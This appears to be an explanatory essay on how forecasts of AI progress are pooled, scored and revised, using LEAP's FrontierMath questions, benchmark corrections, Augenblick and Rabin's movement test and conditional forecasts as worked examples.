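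The surprise of the pooled forecast is also never greater than the average surprise of the panelists. Suppose half of a panel gave an event a 50% chance and the other half gave it 0.1%. If the event happens, their surprise is 1 bit and about 10 bits, an average of 5.5. The pooled probability is about 25%, nearly all of it from the half who said 50%, so the pooled surprise is 2 bits. Both figures are correct, and a reader can't tell which one a published number represents unless the organisers explain it.

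The median is still a good way to combine many forecasts into one. Murphy and colleagues note that researchers have built many more elaborate methods, but that a simple median performs quite well across subjects. Unlike an average, it is little affected by a few extreme forecasts. But measuring surprise requires a good record of what people expected, which a good estimate of the score may not provide.

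### Uncertainty and disagreement

A pooled distribution can be wide because each forecaster is unsure or because the forecasters disagree with one another. The law of total variance separates the two. If panelist $i$ has a distribution with mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$, then

$$\text{total variance} = \underbrace{\text{average of } \sigma_i^2}_{\text{uncertainty within people}} + \underbrace{\text{variance of } \mu_i}_{\text{disagreement between them}}.$$

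On the divided panel, the first part is about 8 and the second is 400, so disagreement makes up 98% of the total.

LEAP's experts are much less polarised than that. Across all the questions that let them express uncertainty, 49% of the variance came from individuals' own uncertainty and 51% from disagreement between them. For the public, only 37% came from individuals' own uncertainty, so people either felt surer or just gave narrower ranges. Treating one typical expert's range as the range of expert opinion leaves out about half of the variance and makes the standard deviation about 30% too small, since $\sqrt{0.49} = 0.7$. Disagreement can also make up a larger share of the variance when forecasts look further ahead. On generative AI at work, it accounted for 35% of the variance in forecasts for 2025 and 47% in forecasts for 2030.

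The even split is approximate. Variance depends heavily on extreme values, which come from the institute's fitted curves, so a different type of curve could change the 49% and the 51%.

Pooling has another flaw, which Murphy and colleagues acknowledge by citing the statisticians Ranjan and Gneiting. Averaging well-calibrated forecasts can produce a badly calibrated one. (Forecasts are well calibrated if events given an 80% chance happen 80% of the time.) Imagine an event with even odds and two forecasters, each with a separate source of information that is right 80% of the time. Each forecaster says 80% or 20%, and each is perfectly calibrated. When both say 80%, their average is 80%, but the true chance is

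$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.8}{0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2} \approx 94\%.$$

The average is too cautious because it doesn't account for the agreement between two separate sources. Unlikely outcomes therefore seem less surprising than they should when compared with the pooled forecast.

How far this applies to LEAP is unclear. The effect is strongest when forecasters know different things, but LEAP's panelists all see the same baseline and mostly read the same news. If individual panelists are overconfident, a wider pooled distribution might even be better calibrated. The institute can settle this only by comparing both versions with many outcomes.

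### What three percentiles can't show

An outcome above a forecaster's 75th percentile carries at least 2 bits of surprise, but the three numbers don't show how much more. A forecaster who gave the outcome a 5% chance (4.3 bits) and one who gave it 0.1% (10 bits) could report the same three numbers, because the top quarter of a forecaster's probability could be spread over every value up to the maximum or packed in just above the 75th percentile.

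For scores with a floor and a ceiling, such as percentages, the institute fills the gap with a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 100%. The fit is reasonable in the middle, where the three answers constrain it, but nothing constrains it near the ends. LEAP's FrontierMath forecast is a good test, because the best score soon passed most of the panel's 75th percentiles.

### LEAP's FrontierMath forecast

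LEAP's Wave 1 question counted only the three easier tiers of FrontierMath problems. The table gives the median of each group's 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles.

| By the end of | Experts | Public | Best score so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 23%, 31%, 41% | 20%, 27%, 35% | 40.7% |
| 2027 | 38%, 55%, 70% | 28%, 38%, 50% | 94% (September 2026) |
| 2030 | 52%, 75%, 93% | 36%, 50%, 65% | 94% (September 2026) |

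The forecast for 2025 looked very accurate for most of that year. Google's Gemini 2.5 reached 29% in August, two points below the experts' median, and still held the record when Murphy and colleagues published their results on 10 November. The record then rose by almost 12 points in seven weeks. The final 40.7% was just below the median expert's 75th percentile of 41.3%, so the surprise was just under 2 bits for the median expert and more than 2 bits for the median member of the public.

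More than three quarters of the experts had a median below 40.7%. This is compatible with a figure of only 2 bits because most experts guessed too low, but few thought a score around 40% was far-fetched. The experts' median was nine points below that of AI Digest's respondents, who had answered about half a year earlier. The baselines probably explain some of this gap, since LEAP showed its panelists 19% while many of AI Digest's respondents started from o3's estimated 24%.

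The 2026 scores were a much bigger surprise, though not to everyone. For the end of 2030, 23% of experts and 6% of the public had a median forecast of at least 90%. The experts in this group were roughly right about the level but expected it about four years too late. (Because many experts answered exactly 90%, the institute averaged the share above 90% and the share at or above it.) Another quarter of the experts had a median of 60% or less.

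Experts with high forecasts often pointed to older tests, such as MATH, where scores rose from 7% to 90% in about three years. Among those with low forecasts, some thought the fastest progress was over, others doubted that AI companies would keep trying to improve at mathematics, and one mathematician doubted that language models could ever excel at complex mathematics. A median of 75% represents none of these positions well.

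How surprising the 94% score is depends on what we assume about the upper tail of the forecast. A best score can't fall, so 94% in 2026 is also the minimum for both later dates. The next table gives the chance of a score of at least 94% under two assumptions, both consistent with the published percentiles. One spreads the top quarter of the probability evenly from the 75th percentile to 100%, and the other fits a beta distribution to the group's three percentiles.

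| Forecast | Top quarter spread evenly | Beta distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, 2027 | 5% (4.3 bits) | 1.2% (6.4 bits) |
| Public, 2027 | 3% (5.1 bits) | 0.002% (15 bits) |
| Experts, 2030 | 21% (2.2 bits) | 23% (2.1 bits) |
| Public, 2030 | 4.3% (4.5 bits) | 0.2% (9 bits) |

For the experts' 2030 forecast, the assumption makes almost no difference, because 94% is just above their 75th percentile. For the public's 2027 forecast, the same three numbers can give odds of about 1 in 33 or about 1 in 40,000, depending on the assumption. Nobody knows which is closer to what people believed, and quite possibly many had no clear opinion about a score that high. One more question, such as the probability of a score above 90%, would have narrowed the range a great deal, and panelists could have answered it in seconds.

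These bits describe the assembled "median expert", so it would also be a mistake to apply them to a particular expert. An expert whose own median for 2030 was 95% wasn't surprised by the level of the score.

### Which version of the test

All of these figures depend on 94% being the kind of score that LEAP asked about, and it may not be. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) describes the corrected set, released on 12 June. In the three tiers that LEAP asked about, Epoch AI corrected 123 problems and removed 5, leaving 295. So 128 of the original 300 problems, or 43%, had errors, far more than the 10% or so that the commenter on Metaculus had guessed.

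The surge in 2026 therefore reflects both better models and a better test. A model gets no points for a correct solution if the answer key is wrong. If errors had spoiled between a third and 43% of the problems, and the best model of 2025 had earned no points on those, its 40.7% would mean that it solved 61% to 71% of the sound ones. The rise in 2026 would then be 23 to 33 points instead of 53, which is still fast progress.

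The best models have almost certainly mastered this kind of problem by now. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the corrected Tier 4, which contains the hardest problems and is excluded from LEAP's question. That score would result from solving 40 of the 41 unpublished problems in the tier. OpenAI paid to develop FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. Under LEAP's rules, the institute can adjust or reject a score if answers have leaked into training.

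Under LEAP's rules, if Epoch AI changes the problems other than by adding Tier 4, the institute will pay to test the leading models on the April 2025 version. The rule is meant to protect forecasters from changes to the benchmark, but here it would bring the errors back. On the old set, a model that solved every sound problem and didn't repeat the problem writers' mistakes would score about 57% if all 128 errors spoiled the answer, or about 67% if a third of the problems were spoiled.

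| How the 2030 question settles | Outcome | Experts' median of 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected problems | At least 94% | At least 19 points too low |
| Original problems, a third spoiled | About 67% | About 8 points too high |
| Original problems, 43% spoiled | About 57% | About 18 points too high |

The institute could therefore record that experts overestimated AI on a test that AI has nearly solved. If the outcome were 57%, the public's median of 50% would be closer to it than the experts' median. The rules allow an exception only if nobody can run the old version, in which case the institute decides with the advice of at least three outside experts. Panelists believed the test was sound when they forecast scores on it, so the corrected version is closer to what most of them had in mind, though their 19% baseline came from the faulty one.

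## Asking the same question again

In the summer of 2025, LEAP asked experts to forecast the best FrontierMath score of 2030. It had not repeated the question by the end of its tenth wave. The median forecast of 75% therefore shows what experts believed that summer, but not whether they changed their minds when the record reached 40.7%, when it reached 94%, or in between. Asking the same people again would show this, provided the question was about the same outcome.

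### Fixed dates and fixed distances

When a panel repeats a question with a fixed date, such as the best score at the end of 2030, every forecast is about the same outcome. When it repeats a question with a fixed distance, such as the best score a year from now, the date being forecast moves forward each time. Wilkinson and Ferro (2026), in *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales*, call the first set of forecasts a fixed-event series and the second a rolling-event series.

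The table shows an invented forecaster who answers both kinds of question in January 2026, when the best score is 40%, and expects scores to rise by 20 points a year. The last two rows show the same forecaster a year later, after an ordinary year and after a slow one that halved the expected growth.

| Asked in | Best score so far | Forecast for a year from now | Forecast for the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
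| January 2026 | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| January 2027, ordinary year | 60% | 80% | 80% |
| January 2027, slow year | 50% | 60% | 60% |

The fixed-distance forecast rises by 20 points after the ordinary year, although the forecaster has learned nothing unexpected, and stays the same after the slow year, although the forecaster now expects much less. Only the fixed-date column shows whether the forecaster's belief about a particular outcome changed.

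Each AI Digest survey asks about the end of the coming year, so every round settles within twelve months and adds to the evidence on how accurate people are. A question about 2030 can be asked several times to record how forecasts change, but it has only one outcome. LEAP's FrontierMath question covers three dates, so it would provide both revisions and several outcomes if the institute asks it again.

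### Why coherent forecasters can't foresee their revisions

Conservation of expected evidence is the rule that today's probability must equal the average of the probabilities one expects to hold later, weighted by how likely each of them is. If $A$ is the event and $E$ is some evidence that may or may not turn up, then

$$P(A) = P(E)\,P(A \mid E) + P(\text{not } E)\,P(A \mid \text{not } E).$$

Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 20% chance and is waiting for a test result. A good result, which has a 40% chance, would raise the forecast to 50%. A bad result must then lower it to zero, because 0.4 × 0.5 already accounts for the whole 20%. A forecaster who expects the result to raise the forecast on average has a reason to raise it now. Mathematicians call a series of forecasts a martingale if the expected next forecast always equals the current one.

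The rule constrains only the average revision, so the most likely revision can still be easy to guess. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) gives the example of a politician who will lose an election if he commits a gaffe in the three weeks before it, and win otherwise. If the chance of a gaffe is one half each week, he starts with a 1 in 8 chance of winning. As long as he avoids one, an ideal forecaster correctly raises the forecast every week, to 1/4, then 1/2, then 1. If the weekly chance of a gaffe were 1%, the forecast would rise in 99 weeks out of 100, and the rare fall would be big enough to balance the small rises on average.

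The rule doesn't apply to medians. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance to a final score of 40% and a 40% chance to a final score of 80%. The median is 40% and the mean is 56%. When the score is known, the median will either stay at 40% or rise to 80%, so the forecaster knows in advance that any revision will be upward. LEAP and AI Digest mostly publish medians, and a median that rises from one round to the next is weaker evidence of a mistake than a rising mean or probability.

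### Testing a series of revisions

The economist William Nordhaus turned the rule into a test in *Forecasting Efficiency* (1987). The test checks whether revisions to the forecast of an event correlate with earlier revisions. If forecasters use everything they know, there should be no correlation. If a rise tends to follow a rise, they are taking in news too slowly. For example, news that justifies a 10-point rise might produce a rise of 5 points this month, 3 next month and 2 the month after.

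Nordhaus applied the test to forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices, and found a positive correlation in 50 of 51 cases. Nordhaus and Durlauf (1984) had already examined about 1,200 revisions from 1978 to 1982. They found that forecasters absorbed news slowly, in a pattern that suggested they disliked large, sudden changes.

Augenblick and Rabin's test needs only the probabilities themselves. They define the movement of a series of forecasts $p_0, p_1, \dots, p_T$ as the sum of its squared changes, and the uncertainty of a forecast as $p(1-p)$, which is largest at 50% and zero at certainty. For a coherent forecaster, the two are linked by

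$$\text{expected } \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} (p_{t+1}-p_t)^2 \;=\; \text{expected reduction in } p(1-p).$$

On average, the more people change their minds, the more certain they should end up. For example, a forecaster might move from 0.2 to 0.5, then to 0.8, and then see the event happen.

| Step | Movement | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.09 | −0.09 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
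| 0.8 to 1 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Total | 0.22 | 0.16 |

A perfectly coherent forecaster could produce this path even though movement exceeds the reduction by 0.06. If the only alternative to the rise at each step was news that ruled the event out, the conservation rule determines the chances of each path.

| Path | Chance | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0 | 60% | 0.04 |
| 0.2, 0.5, 0 | 15% | 0.34 |
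| 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 0 | 5% | 0.82 |
| 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 1 | 20% | 0.22 |

The average movement across the four paths, weighted by their probabilities, is exactly 0.16. No single path has that movement, so distinguishing a coherent forecaster from an incoherent one requires averaging over many questions.

A single series of forecasts can still fail the test if it moves too much. From a starting point of 50%, a coherent forecaster has less than a 5% chance of a total movement above 2.69, which would take four or five swings between 10% and 90%. No single series can fail for moving too little, because a coherent forecast may barely move, as when the politician with a tiny weekly risk of a gaffe wins. Combining many questions helps only if they are independent, and even then the most cautious limits are loose. For 200 independent questions that start at 50%, total movement should be about 50, but Augenblick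 and Rabin's most cautious calculation allows anything from 14.6 to 85.4. Their main test uses a further approximation to get narrower limits.

They applied it to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found that the forecasts moved 20% more than they should have. People who moved too much on one question tended to do so on others. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair moved about the right amount. Nordhaus's professionals, by contrast, revised too little at a time, so we can't assume that people forecasting AI will have either habit.

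Careless answers can also look like overreaction. If someone's March answer is accidentally 5 points too high, the change from their previous answer will be 5 points too high and the change to their next answer 5 points too low. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), which tests how language models update their beliefs, shows that such noise makes even a rational agent appear to overreact. LEAP's panelists spend only a few minutes on each question, so their answers certainly contain some noise.

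### LEAP's first repeated question

Wave 8 repeated a question from Wave 1 about AI's impact on society by 2040. Panelists divided their probability among the levels of a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, on which credit cards are at Level 7 (a technology of the decade), electricity at 8 (the century), agriculture at 9 (the millennium) and the rise of humans at 10. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times, so drop-out can't explain the change in their average.

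| Group | Mean level, summer 2025 | Mean level, spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

About 74% of people stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% raised it by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one. If those shares apply to the 264 people, about 40 made a large move up and 29 a large move down. If large moves were equally likely in either direction, a gap at least that wide would occur about 23% of the time. Random error in both surveys could account for many of the large moves. The level each person thought most likely gives clearer evidence of a change. The share of experts who chose Level 8 rose from 38% to 53%, and the superforecasters' most common choice changed from Level 7 to Level 8.

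Whether +0.20 is a large move depends on how uncertain people were beforehand. In Wave 8 the experts on average gave 35% to Level 8, 24% to Level 9 and 11% to Level 10. For the mean to be 8.06, the remaining 30% must average about 6.7, which makes the variance at least 1.2. Augenblick and Rabin show that when a forecaster reports a mean, its expected squared movement equals the expected fall in variance. If uncertainty about 2040 disappears at a steady rate, nine months should remove about 5% of the variance, or 0.06, and the mean should typically move by the square root of that, about 0.24. Some of the variance is disagreement between experts, and if that accounts for half of it, the typical move falls to about 0.17.

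The experts' revision is therefore a typical size for coherent forecasters after nine months of news. If the superforecasters were similarly uncertain, their revision was about 1.6 to 2.3 times the typical size. That is a noticeable change of mind but weak evidence of a mistake. Nordhaus's test can't be used yet because it compares one revision with the next, which requires at least three rounds, and LEAP has held two.

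The superforecasters closed about half of the gap between themselves and the experts, which shrank from 0.36 levels to 0.17. An expert might well have predicted this in 2025 without violating conservation of expected evidence, which only rules out predicting your own average revision, not the revisions of someone you think is wrong.

### Cotra's revision

Ajeya Cotra's forecast of METR's time horizon changed much more. In January, the forecast had a median of 24 hours, with the middle 60% between 15 and about 40 hours. By 5 March, Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) called the forecasts for software engineering "much too conservative". Claude Opus 4.6's estimated time horizon of 12 hours already accounted for more than half of the doublings Cotra had expected for the whole year. Cotra's new guess was more than 100 hours.

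If a coherent forecaster gives an event probability $p$, the chance of ever raising it to $q$ is at most $p/q$, because otherwise the average later probability would be higher than $p$. Fitting a bell curve to the logarithms of Cotra's January numbers gives about a 1% chance of more than 100 hours. Seven weeks later, Cotra thought that outcome more likely than not. Under the January forecast, a revision that big had at most about a 2% chance of ever happening.

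Cotra never stated the 1%, though; it comes from the fitted tail. If Cotra would have given 5% to more than 100 hours, the bound rises to 10%. Cotra had also published forecasts of five measured quantities and 14 milestones in January, and the March post was about the area where those forecasts looked worst. If the 19 forecasts were independent and each had a 2% chance of a revision this dramatic, the chance of at least one would be about 32%.

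Doubling a forecast is much less remarkable. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, on software engineering (SWE), gives a probability of slightly under 30% that AI will fully automate its own research and development by the end of 2028, up from about 15%. A coherent forecaster who starts at 15% can have up to a 50% chance of reaching 30% at some point. The post describes its guesses as unstable on reflection, so part of the change may be noise.

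Cotra's probability that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2026 was 10% in January and about 10% again in March. In between, other forecasters said it seemed a bit high, but after Opus 4.6 it felt right to Cotra again. Surveys taken only in January and March would have recorded no change. The equality between movement and reduction holds for any two dates, so it still applies to a series with gaps, but finding out which release changed someone's mind requires more frequent answers.

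### Does a run of rises show irrational forecasting?

Conservation of expected evidence seems to support the serious charge that AI forecasters are ignoring something they could have known. Coherent forecasters can't expect their own revisions to be upward on average, yet forecasts of AI have risen again and again. Such a long run of rises would be very unlikely if the revisions were unpredictable. If the charge is right, everybody should raise their forecasts now, without waiting for more news.

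The starting point is sound for probabilities and means, but not for medians. The claim that forecasts keep rising is mostly true. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) calls AI a "forecasting anomaly" because the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated its progress every year, though some experts Alexander spoke to don't think there is a problem. Alexander cites forecasts from the summer of 2026 that gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year.

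Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, report a similar change in their forecasts of when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. New models were only part of the reason. METR had released a new version of its time horizon measure, the group had reanalysed older data, and Kokotajlo had lowered the time horizon needed for the milestone from 3 years to 1 year after seeing Opus 4.6. After this run of big changes, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, that their timelines had become only slightly shorter.

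Cotra's forecasts for the end of 2025, by contrast, were too high on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, as Planned Obsolescence reported in January. A forecaster who corrected for those errors would have lowered the benchmark forecasts for 2026, and the time horizon forecast would have been even further off. Todd says a revenue forecast of $225 billion for the end of 2026 might prove too high, and notes that most forecasters were right to expect no large effects on GDP or employment yet.

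The claim that a long run of rises is very unlikely is the weak step, because it treats each revision as independent when all of the forecasters watched the same few years of AI. Todd explains the misses by saying that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last or fall back to the older trend, and Todd's forecasts were often halfway between the two. Cotra did something similar in January 2026, starting from a long-run trend that pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours and raising the forecast to 24 in case the recent pace was faster.

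Suppose a forecaster gives equal chances to a slow trend, with a doubling every seven months, and a fast one, with a doubling every four. Each quarter brings evidence that points to the right trend two times out of three. (The numbers are illustrative.) If the evidence points to the fast trend three times in a row, the forecasts change like this:

| After | Chance of the fast trend | Expected doublings per year |
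|---|---|---|
| No evidence | 50% | 2.4 |
| One quarter | 67% | 2.6 |
| Two quarters | 80% | 2.7 |
| Three quarters | 89% | 2.9 |

The forecaster has followed the rule exactly and revised upward every time. Before the first quarter, the chance of three rises in a row was 1 in 6, and so was the chance of three falls. A thousand forecasters who reasoned the same way and read the same news would all have revised upward too, so their revisions should count as a single piece of evidence.

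The charge can't be dismissed completely, though. In this model, the rises shrink as the forecaster becomes sure of the fast trend. If forecasts keep rising by as much as before, the forecaster must have left out a possibility, such as a trend faster than either of the two. Todd also admits to putting too little weight on further acceleration. This is a mistake about the world that even a perfectly coherent forecaster can make, because coherence doesn't require starting with sensible possibilities. Still, forecasters who had read about the misses of 2022 and 2025 had some reason to consider faster trends, and it becomes harder to blame the shared history each time the same miss recurs. Todd says forecasters had made this correction by the end of 2025 and that later forecasts were more accurate. A proper check would need the same people's revisions on subjects whose news has little to do with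 AI.

### Writing the revision down in advance

Forecasters can also record in advance how new results would change their forecasts. A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event assuming another happens first. In August 2025, METR published a pilot study, run with the Forecasting Research Institute, that asked 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters how particular evaluation results would change their forecasts of faster AI research.

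The main question was the chance that "effective compute" would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024, a threefold acceleration. Effective compute measures progress between two models by how much more computing power the older methods would have needed to match the newer model, so it counts better algorithms as well as bigger computers.

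| Median forecast of a threefold acceleration | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| With no condition | 20% | 8% |
| If evaluations show AI beating human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |

The condition reduces the gap between the groups from 12 points to 2.5, so most of their disagreement was about whether AI would manage month-long projects rather than what would follow if it did. But the groups still disagreed about extreme effects on society, such as world energy use halving or doubling within a year. The experts' medians were above 18% for all four such outcomes and the superforecasters' were below 0.5%, and even assuming a tenfold acceleration didn't close the gap.

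Conservation of expected evidence limits what else a forecaster with these numbers can consistently believe. A superforecaster who says 8% now and 18% after the result can't think the result more than 44% likely, since 0.44 × 18% already comes to 8%. One who gives it a 30% chance should drop to about 3.7% if it doesn't happen. An expert who goes from 20% to 20.5% either thinks the result is almost no evidence about acceleration or is nearly certain it will happen. An expert who is 90% certain of it should fall to 15.5% if it doesn't happen.

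This also explains why neither group thought that AI beating humans on RE-Bench would tell them much. Many participants already expected AI to saturate the benchmark by 2027. If someone is 95% sure of a result, seeing it can raise their 8% forecast for another event to at most 8.4%. A disappointing score could change that forecast much more.

These calculations apply to one person's numbers, but the published figures are medians, which may come from different people. The median of eight experts' answers is the midpoint between the fourth and fifth highest, so one person changing their answer by one point could have produced the half-point rise. METR warns that some of the pilot's summary figures are fragile because participants disagreed by several orders of magnitude.

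Alexander notes the known problem that conditional forecasts don't necessarily show cause and effect. People might expect a worse economy after a Democratic win because a bad economy helps Democrats win, even if voting for them wouldn't harm it. This doesn't matter for recording revisions, because a panelist who says 18% only has to state what they would believe after seeing the result, whatever the cause. AI systems may be poor substitutes for human panelists here. About a year before Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

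Conditional forecasts are most useful when the question is asked again later. If AI beats human researchers on month-long projects, the organisers can go back to the same superforecasters and compare their new answers with the 18%. Someone who answers 10% has either learned something else since or changed their forecast less than they said they would, and a written rationale could help show which.
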